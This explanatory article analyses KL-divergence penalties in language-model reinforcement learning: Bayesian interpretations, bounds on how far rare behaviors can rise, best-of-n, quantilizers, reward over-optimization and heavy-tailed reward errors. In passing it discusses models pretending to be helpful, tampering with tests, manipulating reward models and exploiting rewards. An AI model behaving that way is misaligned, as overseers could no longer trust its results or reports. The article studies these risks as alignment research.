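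The Bayesian reading applies whether or not the reward is any good, because every bounded reward defines a likelihood and therefore a posterior. When OpenAI accidentally reversed the reward in one training run, the run still had a proper Bayesian target, which was the original model's distribution over text, updated on the evidence that people had rated the text as badly as possible. The prior is whichever model developers choose as the reference, often a supervised fine-tuned one.

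### Conditioning a predictor

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the posterior a role in a safety proposal. It treats a pretrained language model as a predictor of the world as observed through the process that collected its training data. A prompt conditions the model on the existence of some text, and the model infers what kind of world would contain that text and predicts what comes next. Developers could condition it on, say, a capable human researcher starting a difficult project, and ask for the result a year later. They would get a prediction of what a person would write, without training an agent with goals of its own. One of the main dangers is that the model might predict a malign AI's output instead of a human's.

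A prompt can specify only particular text, whereas a reward can express an indirect condition, such as that the response meets some standard. In *Interactions with other approaches*, the part of this work that deals with fine-tuning, Hubinger and colleagues discuss the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which holds that RLHF produces a predictive model that implements some conditional of the pretrained distribution, rather than, for example, some sort of agent. They write that a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true if the result of Korbak, Perez and Buckley held in practice, but they are unsure whether that result does hold.

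Some rewards have only two values, such as Hubinger and colleagues' example of 1 if a cat is in the camera frame and 0 otherwise. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that under such a reward, the optimum approaches the reference conditioned on success as β approaches zero. Of all policies that always succeed, this conditioned policy has the smallest KL divergence from the reference. At larger β the optimum still fails some of the time, and how often depends on the reference. For a 90% success rate, β has to be about 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it succeeds half the time.

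Most rewards don't correspond to such a clear condition. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model rewarded for beautiful images might learn to predict a more beautiful world, or whatever a particular rater finds beautiful. Training for helpfulness might produce a prediction of a very helpful AI, or of an AI that is pretending to be helpful. If two characters give equally rewarded responses, KL-penalized training leaves their relative odds the same as under the reference. The outcome therefore depends on how likely the reference made each character, which developers don't know how to determine.

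The strength of the update depends on β. If exp(r) is the likelihood of one piece of evidence, exp(r/β) is the likelihood of 1/β identical pieces. InstructGPT's β of 0.02 would count each judgment 50 times, and Anthropic's 0.001 would count it a thousand times. A commenter on the post by Hubinger and colleagues similarly worried that penalties in practice are so weak that training may resemble an update on a pretend dataset with 50 copies of each example. Such an update still has a well-defined posterior, but very little of the caution that people associate with Bayesian reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping the reward bounded, which limits the size of the update, or asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of their answer as the reward.

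### Whether closeness to human text is worth anything in itself

Korbak also presented the paper in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, where commenters argued about why a model should stay near the original distribution. Paul Christiano, a coauthor of OpenAI's early papers on the method, found the separation of the two tasks valuable but doubted that the original distribution deserved special treatment. Christiano thought a model should often have no randomness, because the best action isn't random, and that if people want ten varied answers, the reward should favor variety. Staying close to web text seemed to Christiano "more of a hack", useful mostly because it keeps the policy exploring and changes it slowly enough for the reward model to keep up.

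In a comment collected in *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, Korbak replied that web text may already be approximately aligned with human preferences, so the reward only has to correct it. Korbak added that a Bayesian should still have some prior and not trust a reward model blindly.

The arithmetic supports Korbak's argument if the unwanted text is a small share of the total, since conditioning a reference to avoid the worst tenth of its responses takes a KL divergence of only about 0.11 nats. The premise that web text is nearly aligned is harder to defend. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), lists insults and threats, leaked private information and widespread falsehoods among the things models pick up from it. A falsehood that most people repeat is also likely under the reference, so the prior would not help remove it, and the reward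 would have to reliably distinguish it from the truth.

Another participant disagreed with Christiano for a different reason. Christiano's plan depends on people eventually being able to give good feedback on difficult tasks, such as getting a model to say what is true. Someone who expects that to fail has a reason to stay close to existing data, to avoid optimizing bad feedback too hard. And if the goal is a model that predicts the world well, staying close to the data is the goal itself rather than a hack. This argument only requires the errors in human text to be less dangerous than those a policy would find by optimizing a faulty reward, even if web text isn't well aligned.

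Jacob Hilton, a coauthor of the InstructGPT paper, thought the theory made little difference at the time. Hilton expected that as long as training changed a policy only slightly, any reasonable method of raising the reward and controlling the size of the change would work, with or without an explicit penalty. Korbak found this plausible but replied that such methods limit KL implicitly, so they can still count as updating a prior.

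The most important doubt came from a commenter who argued that language models matter for alignment research as stand-ins for future agents that will act over many steps, and that such agents should collapse onto the best action. Korbak conceded much of this. If people want a decision-maker and train on language only as a means to build one, staying close to the original distribution may have only instrumental value. But if they want a conversational source of knowledge and common sense, closeness to human knowledge and ways of reasoning may be valuable in itself. The Bayesian argument for the penalty is therefore weakest for the systems in which people would most like to preserve human values.

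### From the optimum to a trained model

Everything so far describes π*, but a real training run may not get near it. Models trained with reinforcement learning often undergo mode collapse, where they get stuck on one kind of successful answer and ignore others that are equally good. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this shouldn't happen at the Bayesian optimum, and give this as a reason to suspect that training doesn't reach it.

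Some collapse comes from the optimum itself, though. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a small β and varied rewards, the optimum concentrates on the top-scoring responses. With equal rewards, it never makes a correct answer that was rare under the reference more likely than one that was common. They conclude that perfect optimization with unlimited computing power would still often produce a narrow policy. To make all good answers equally likely, they had to change the reward to offset differences in how likely those answers were under the reference.

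A change in the odds between equally rewarded answers would be a clearer sign that training has missed the optimum. Dymetman shows how this can happen in a toy model small enough to compute exactly. The outputs are sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its last token matches its first. Of the 27 possible sequences, 9 are correct, and the reference produces a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The policy being trained chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it has no direct way to match the last token to the first. With β at 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and with β at 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. The optimum would have kept the reference's odds among all nine correct sequences, including the six that don't repeat a single token, which make up about half of the reference's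 correct output.

This happened because the toy model could not represent the exact target. The policies it can represent that are nearly always correct are also very narrow, and a small β makes correctness count for far more than closeness to the reference. Dymetman expects the same in real language models, since memorizing one good answer is much easier than reproducing the right probabilities for all the good answers. However, the toy model is a deliberately extreme case, and Dymetman presents the conclusion as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem about large models.

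Results from larger models point the same way. Dymetman cites several studies in which training on verifiable rewards made models more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts, sometimes less likely than the base model. The optimal policy can't be less likely than the reference to succeed at least once on any training prompt, because its chance of a correct answer on each attempt is at least as high. These studies aren't a clean test, though, because evaluations use other prompts and not all such training includes the penalty. *ARMOR* (2026) reports experiments that did include a reverse-KL penalty. The models dropped valid lines of reasoning that the reference had used, their performance suffered, and the forward KL rose sharply.

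Training can also stop long before it reaches the optimum. Someone replying to the commenter who worried about 50 copies conceded that KL-penalized training approximates a Bayesian update only once it has run for enough steps to converge, and that nobody had worked out how many steps a language model needs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge a related gap, that their account doesn't explain why reward rose roughly with the square root of KL during Anthropic's training runs.

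Stopping training before it reaches the optimum can make a model safer than the optimal policy would be. An algorithm that learns from the model's own samples will almost never see a response that the reference policy gives once in a billion times, even if the optimal policy would give it constantly. The model can still learn that response in stages if partial versions of it also earn reward, because each stage makes the next more likely to be sampled.

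Finally, the algorithm may have a different target. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives the policies at which GRPO would settle and finds that they combine the reference with the reward by a rule other than the exponential one. Even in theory, then, GRPO doesn't lead to the tilted reference distribution, so that distribution's guarantees, including the one about equally rewarded responses, don't automatically carry over.

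## How much a given number of nats lets a model change

A measured KL divergence from the reference policy limits what the trained policy can do, regardless of the reward, the optimization algorithm, or whether training reached the tilted reference distribution. The limit is strict for behavior that the reference policy almost never shows and very loose for everything else.

### How likely a rare behavior can become

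Take any kind of response, such as one that contains a threat. Let q be its probability under the reference, p its probability under the trained policy, and D the KL divergence between the two policies. Now sort all responses into two bins, threats and everything else. Sorting discards information, so it can only make the two policies harder to tell apart, and the KL between the two-bin distributions is at most D:

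$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} \;\le\; D$$

The terms p log p + (1−p) log(1−p) are lowest at p = 1/2, where they add up to −log 2. The term −(1−p) log(1−q) is never negative, so the inequality still holds without it. What remains is p log(1/q) − log 2 ≤ D, or

$$p \;\le\; \frac{D + \log 2}{\log(1/q)}$$

This proof comes from *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017). *Notes on Hydrodynamic Limits and Related Topics* (2026) gives a slightly tighter version of the bound, with log(1 + 1/q) in the denominator, but the two are practically the same for rare behavior. The table shows the highest probability the bound allows.

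| Probability under the reference | KL of 1 nat | KL of 10 nats | KL of 100 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.25 | no limit | no limit |
| 1 in a million | 0.12 | 0.77 | no limit |
| 1 in a billion | 0.08 | 0.52 | no limit |
| 1 in a trillion (10⁻¹²) | 0.06 | 0.39 | no limit |
| 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.87 |

A policy can nearly reach these numbers. At 10 nats, it can raise a behavior from one in a million responses to 76% of them by increasing that behavior's share and leaving the relative odds of all other responses unchanged.

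The bound falls slowly as q shrinks because it depends on the logarithm of q. Making a one-in-a-million behavior another million times rarer under the reference only halves the bound. This matters a lot for behavior that is serious even when uncommon. A limit of 10 nats guarantees that a model does something in at most 1% of its responses only if the reference gives that behavior a probability below about 10⁻⁴³⁷. Even 0.1 nats can turn a one-in-a-million behavior into one that appears in about 1.2% of responses, a 12,000-fold increase.

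### Always doing what the reference rarely does

The same arithmetic gives the KL divergence for a complete change in behavior. Suppose a behavior has probability q under the reference policy, and the trained policy always shows it while keeping the reference's relative odds among the responses that do. Each of those responses becomes 1/q times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is log(1/q). Dymetman proved that no policy that always shows the behavior can have a lower KL divergence.

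One nat is therefore enough for a model to always do something that the reference does in 37% of responses. Five nats is enough if the reference does it once in 148 responses, and 10 nats is enough if the reference does it once in about 22,000. If the model only has to do it half the time, 10 nats is enough for a behavior that the reference shows once in 1.9 billion responses.

This also applies to losing a good habit, because never showing the habit means always giving responses without it. If the reference answers honestly in 9,999 responses out of 10,000, a policy that never answers honestly can have a KL divergence of only 9.2 nats.

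### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a useful comparison because it changes a model's behavior without any training. The reference writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of this procedure from the reference is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 1,000, the best-of-n formula gives 5.9 nats. Stiennon and colleagues and several later papers treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true KL in this case cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same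 response twice among its n samples, which is probably true of most long responses.

Choosing the best of n answers uses only about 5.9 nats when n is 1,000, and the figure grows very slowly as n increases. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) took n up to 60,000 and reached only about 10 nats. They found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. Best-of-n searches near the reference, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy produced by the previous step. Without a penalty, KL in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare how much optimization different methods have done.

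Best-of-n is also much safer than its KL divergence implies. It can return a threat only if at least one of the n samples is a threat, which has probability at most n times q. With n = 1,000, a behavior with a one-in-a-million probability can rise to at most one in a thousand. The KL bound allows an arbitrary policy with the same divergence, 5.9 nats, to produce that behavior 48% of the time.

A policy with a small reverse KL can still lose the reference's ordinary behavior. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of n − 1 − log n on the forward KL of best-of-n, which is about 992 nats for n = 1,000. The forward KL is close to this bound when sampled responses are unlikely to repeat, because most responses the reference would write have almost no chance of scoring higher than 999 others.

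Beirami and colleagues write that a small KL is desirable because it implies that the reference's capabilities are largely preserved. That may be a good rule of thumb, but the guarantee behind it is weak. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses Pinsker's inequality to show that if rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, the average reward can rise by at most that maximum times √(KL/2). The same limit applies to decreases, and to any score with a limited range, including test accuracy. At 0.02 nats, accuracy on the measured prompts can change by at most 10 percentage points. From 2 nats upward, the inequality doesn't rule out a fall from 100% to zero.

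### Quantilizers and a cap on the probability ratio

KL divergence is an average of log ratios, so a policy can make a few responses far more likely if it still gives them rarely. A stricter rule would cap the ratio for every response. In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed an agent that does this, called a quantilizer. It starts with a base distribution over actions, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the best 10% in proportion to their base probabilities.

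If f is the fraction, no action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as before. For any cost c that is never negative, it follows directly that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]$$

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, a 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if nobody knows what the cost is. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy with the same expected utility can guarantee a lower hidden cost. This is because all of the cost might fall on the action whose probability has increased by the largest factor.

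KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee. The general inequality in *Notes on Hydrodynamic Limits and Related Topics* is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(D + \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{\alpha c}\right]\right)$$

for any positive α. The average on the right is of the exponential of the cost, so a rare but extreme cost can dominate it. If costs are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not rare enough, that average is infinite and there is no bound at all. (Heavy-tailed errors in a reward model cause similar trouble.)

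Suppose a catastrophe would do a million units of harm and the reference policy causes it once in a trillion responses, for an expected harm of a millionth of a unit. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1/22,026 of responses has a KL divergence of 10 nats, and its expected harm is at most 0.022 units. Another policy with the same KL divergence could cause the catastrophe in 39% of responses, for an expected harm of nearly 390,000 units.

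If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which is the tilted reference distribution, makes no response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. At β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, it would be about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large to be a meaningful limit. A policy that misses the optimum can also exceed this limit.

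According to MIRI's announcement, quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and depend strongly on the base distribution. One problem with repetition is that a quantilizer allowed to make each of ten successive choices ten times as likely can make the whole sequence ten billion times as likely. Carey adds that the guarantee is useful only if there is a limit on how far an action's true value can exceed its stated utility. Without that limit, rare and hugely valuable actions could offset common harmful ones in the base distribution's average, and only exact imitation would then have a guarantee.

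Carey also tested the idea in three simple control tasks and games with deliberately flawed rewards. In all three, quantilizers did better on the true objective than agents trained to maximize the flawed reward. They clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only in the simulated hopping robot task, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. These quantilizers were networks trained on the best human attempts, so they only approximated the distribution the theorem applies to.

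### Why a small reported figure can mislead

The numbers in the table are for whole responses. A response's KL is the expected sum of the KLs at each token, so a per-token average has to be multiplied by the length of the response. Even 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens. Ziegler and colleagues' target for cheerful continuations was about 40 times as high per token, but the texts were so short that the total KL was only a tenth as large.

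A per-token average also doesn't show how unevenly the change is spread. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared base models token by token with versions trained on verifiable rewards, using the trained versions' responses to competition math problems. The base and trained models' next-token probabilities were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, a method without a KL penalty, and at over 98% for a model trained with SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe.

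The few remaining positions strongly affected accuracy. Replacing a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices as it wrote raised accuracy toward the trained model's level. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's responses lowered accuracy to the base model's level. These experiments tested mathematical skill, but a decision to cheat could also depend on equally few tokens.

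But a large total KL doesn't prove that a model's conduct has changed. Slight differences in phrasing could add up to 100 nats. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy raise its KL without affecting the reward, and that very small, well-targeted changes could substantially alter its behavior while adding little KL.

Similarly, the KL averaged over prompts can be small even if the model changes a lot on a few of them. A model with a KL of 100 nats on 1% of prompts and none on the others has an average of 1 nat. Even a much smaller average allows a serious change. If a model behaves normally on 99% of prompts, but on the other 1% always does something that the reference would do once in a million times, its KL is 13.8 nats on those prompts and 0.14 nats on average. Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove their inequality for averages too, but it then limits only the average probability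 of the behavior. In their theoretical work, Cohen and colleagues avoid this with a much stricter requirement than any average over a batch of prompts. They take the maximum KL over everything the agent might observe, and count the agent's whole lifetime instead of a single response.

Finally, a KL measured on training prompts doesn't limit how the model behaves on other prompts. If a company trains a model on math problems and reports a KL of 5 nats, the model's responses to someone in distress could still have changed by much more. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so training on one can alter the other. After training, developers can measure the KL on other prompts by sampling responses from the new model and computing their probabilities under both the new model and the reference, but only for prompts they think to try.

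### Which behavior the bound protects against

The budgets in published work are large by the standard of the table. Ziegler and colleagues used 6 or 10 nats, Cohen and colleagues used 10 and 20 nats in an experiment, and Bai and colleagues reported a range below 100 nats. At 100 nats, the bound does not limit any behavior that the reference produces more often than about once in 10⁴⁴ responses.

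Figures for the total KL of a whole response are hard to find for recent reasoning models. *Sparse but Critical* uses Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of KL, which can't exceed 0.69 nats per token and can't be converted into KL. But even very sparse changes could add up to a large total KL. If 2% of the tokens in a 10,000-token response had a KL of 0.5 nats each, those tokens would add up to 100 nats.

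A lower KL isn't always safer. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), researchers gave a model safety training and adjusted β to control its KL from the reference. Below their chosen KL threshold, larger values led to higher safety rewards after the model was fine-tuned on something else. This makes sense if the reference wasn't especially safe, since the model then had to move away from it to become safer.

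How much a given number of nats can change a model's values depends largely on how often the reference already shows the behavior. A policy that always writes one particular string of 24 tokens, each with a one in 10,000 chance under the reference, has a KL divergence of 221 nats. OpenAI's sign-flipped model may have needed less than 5 nats to write only explicit text. People flatter, lie, evade questions and take credit for others' work, and they write about all of it, so a model of human text gives such conduct a probability that 10 nats can easily raise to near certainty. The penalty is much better at ruling out text that no person would write than at ruling out this conduct.

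A KL limit rules out a disastrous action by an AI agent only if the reference model is unlikely enough to take that action, and this probability is very hard to find out. Checking by sampling that the reference does something only once in a trillion responses would take trillions of samples. A language model can compute the probability of one specific text, but countless texts could carry out the same kind of action. The probability also depends on the situation. A reference model that would almost never tamper with a test when asked a simple coding question may be far more likely to do so after 50 failed attempts, and the probability at that point determines how much KL the tampering adds.

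## What the penalty does when the reward is wrong

When the reward is accurate, moving away from the reference policy is desirable. The KL penalty mainly guards against errors in the reward, and how well it works depends on the kind of error.

### Over-optimization in a controlled experiment

Over-optimization occurs when the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. Tracking it with human judges is expensive because they have to rate new responses at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

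As the policy moved away from its starting point, gold reward rose and then fell. Writing d for √KL, they found that these formulas fit the curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. In best-of-n sampling, gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. In reinforcement learning the decline is slower, and the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. The second formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to n = 60,000.

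One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy picked the best of 10 answers, it chose "A sponge". When it picked from 100, it chose an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Single questions are noisy, though, and from 30,000 answers the proxy chose one about a pothole that the gold model rated above the sponge.

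Larger proxies had a smaller fitted β, so gold reward peaked higher and at a higher KL. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size had less effect on over-optimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better and so gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

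Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate set, Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient and found that gold reward depended only on the KL the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made training settle at a lower KL, which had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. At a given KL, the penalized runs had higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward. The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

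If this result holds generally, a developer could get the same quality by training without a penalty and stopping at the right KL. The penalty would still be convenient, since it would keep a long run from drifting past that point, but it would not make responses better at a given distance from the reference. The experiment can't show whether the penalty preserved anything that the gold model didn't score, such as honesty in unusual situations, and it can't reveal errors that the gold model shares with its proxies. Gao and colleagues also expect that their curves may break down for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

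### Why reward grows with the square root of KL

When Anthropic trained its first assistant in 2022, reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL. The researchers attribute this to the policy staying close to its starting point for most of the training.

To see how this works, multiply the reference probability of each response y by 1 + εh(y), where ε is small and h averages zero under the reference. The average reward changes by ε times the average of h(y)r(y), so it is proportional to ε. The KL has its minimum, zero, at the reference, so it has no term proportional to ε and starts with ε²/2 times the average of h². Reward is therefore proportional to √KL. If h points in the best possible direction, the gain is

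$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the reference's responses.

When rewards are normally distributed, the same formula also holds for large changes. Tilting the reference distribution shifts the average reward by σ²/β without changing its spread, and the resulting KL is σ²/(2β²), where β is again the KL coefficient. A gain of two standard deviations requires a KL of 2 nats, and a gain of four requires 8. This may be why the relation held over such a wide range in practice.

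The Anthropic team conjectured that where the relation holds, training may only be selecting among behaviors the model already has, and that a departure from it would indicate new ones. If so, a departure would be a useful warning sign for anyone trying to preserve a model's original behavior.

A steady rise in reward with √KL is weak evidence that true quality is improving. The team also split its human comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, and optimized policies against one model while scoring them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's scores were lower. Because both models could make the same mistakes, this test probably understates how much the reward overstates true quality.

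### How much KL the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for how over-optimization depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, and prove that the gain in true reward is at most

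$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the chance that a response is relevant to the prompt. The first term in the minimum gives the √KL relation. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and carry no information about any others. A policy can do no better than pick the best relevant response among the compared ones, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 log m) above the average.

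The useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, so collecting 500 times as many comparisons adds only about 6 nats. Allowing more KL than the data supports can't raise the best achievable true reward, and it gives the policy more room to exploit errors in the proxy reward.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any amount of optimization. A curve based on √(log M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation, far more than curves based on M or √M. It was harder to distinguish from a curve based on log M, which fit about equally well for the smallest proxy. The results still held when they added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

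They optimized by best-of-n sampling and by reweighting samples from the reference, without training a policy. Their KL budgets therefore don't transfer directly to reinforcement learning, where some of the KL comes from changes that don't affect the reward. A reinforcement learning run that reaches 50 nats of KL has not necessarily gone beyond what its data supports.

Too strong a penalty can also limit how much a model improves. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories using an online form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses and has the KL coefficient built into its loss. One language model judged the pairs, and a larger one, trained on Reddit votes, served as the gold standard. Of five coefficients between 0.1 and 0.002, the smallest produced the best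 stories by the gold model's ratings, peaking at 1,122 points on an Elo scale like the one used in chess, while the largest never reached 400.

These runs were fairly short, and gold ratings generally improved as the penalty weakened, so the runs may have ended before over-optimization began. The KL records are too unreliable to show how far each policy had moved from the reference policy. In a longer run with a different judge and a penalty coefficient of 0.02, the gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501, so the penalty did not prevent over-optimization in that run.

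Stories also became less varied even when their gold ratings were high. In one of the more successful configurations, 94% of the stories at the peak rating began with the same line. People would not write that way, and a reward model that compares two stories at a time cannot detect this repetition.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Extreme scores are very rare under the rewards considered so far. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when they are more common. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the paper, the proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are a familiar example, while the normal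 distribution is light-tailed.

They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL as close to zero as one likes. To construct one, choose a high threshold t and let q be the probability that the reference exceeds it. Raise that probability to c/t, for some constant c, and keep the relative odds the same among responses above the threshold and among those below it. The average reward rises by roughly c or more, since a fraction c/t of responses now score above t. The KL is at most about

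$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{q}$$

For a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/q) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so as t increases, the KL goes to zero while the gain in reward remains.

Suppose the error is never below 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x³. Seven errors in eight are then below 2. Responses with errors above t have an average error of 1.5t, which gives these results:

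| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t, reference | Probability of exceeding t, new policy | Gain in average proxy reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.03 nats |

If the error were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a KL of 0.15 nats could raise the average by only about 0.5. In the first row, the new policy behaves like the reference in 99% of its responses. If true utility is light-tailed, its average can hardly change at such a small KL, so almost all of the gain is error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, because the policy scores very well on the proxy but is no better than the model it started from.

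Raising the KL coefficient β doesn't help, because for any β, a large enough t makes the penalty negligible, so the penalized objective has no maximum. The constant Z in the formula for the tilted reference distribution is then infinite. Language models can write only finitely many responses of a given length, so their rewards always have a maximum. But the same problem arises if the errors are heavy-tailed up to very large values.

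The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them, and training would almost never sample responses this rare. Kwa and colleagues give an informal reason to expect reward exploitation in runs that hold KL at a fixed target. Suppose a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how severely. More severe exploits raise the reward a lot for little extra KL. Once most of the reward comes from exploits, the policy can let ordinary quality fall back toward the reference's level and use the KL this frees for further exploits.

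### Light-tailed errors and independence

Outcomes are much better if the error X is light-tailed and independent of true utility V. Kwa and colleagues state that true utility then grows without limit as the KL coefficient β approaches zero, provided that utility has no upper bound. The reason is easiest to see when both tails are as light as a normal distribution's. The exponential multiplier in the tilted reference distribution splits into two factors, exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the first factor raises V exactly as much as it would if there were no error. If both are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the average of each rises by 1/β, so half of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true utility.

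Under these conditions a weaker penalty is always better, which contradicts the decline Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the reward model's errors are not independent of response quality in practice. Some features that fool a reward model also make a response worse. Gao and colleagues had suggested answer length as a possible example. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where the extra length is useful.

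A proxy can fail even if its average error is zero at every level of quality. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, true utility is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy has no error for responses more than one standard deviation from the mean, and a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. Among responses that score above 6, mediocre ones with a large positive error are about a million times as common as excellent ones. The average true utility of the responses above a given score stays below 1, however high that score is.

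To find out which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normally distributed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score unusually high. Using the best one they found in 1% of responses would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 but require a KL divergence of more than 13 nats, because the sequence is so improbable under the Llama model.

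This suggests that catastrophic Goodhart was not a practical problem for those models, but it doesn't prove it. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards don't strictly imply light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues also point out that a bounded reward prevents the failure altogether. But clipping a reward to bound it can introduce another error. If developers clip a trading system's profits and losses to a fixed range during training, the system has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

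The paper concludes that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has. If a model trained with the penalty still behaves well and in humanlike ways, that may be due as much to the kind of errors in its reward model as to the penalty.

### Penalizing large probability ratios

The policies in the table keep their KL low because KL depends only on the logarithm of each probability ratio. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

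$$\chi^2(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1$$

χ² is about 100,000 for the policy in the first row of the table and about 100 million for the policy in the second, even though the second policy's KL is 500 times smaller. A limit on χ² also restricts rare behavior much more tightly than a limit on KL does. If χ² is 1, KL can be at most 0.69 nats, and a behavior that appears in one in a million of the reference policy's responses can rise to at most about 0.1%. A limit of 0.69 nats on KL alone would let it rise to about 7%.

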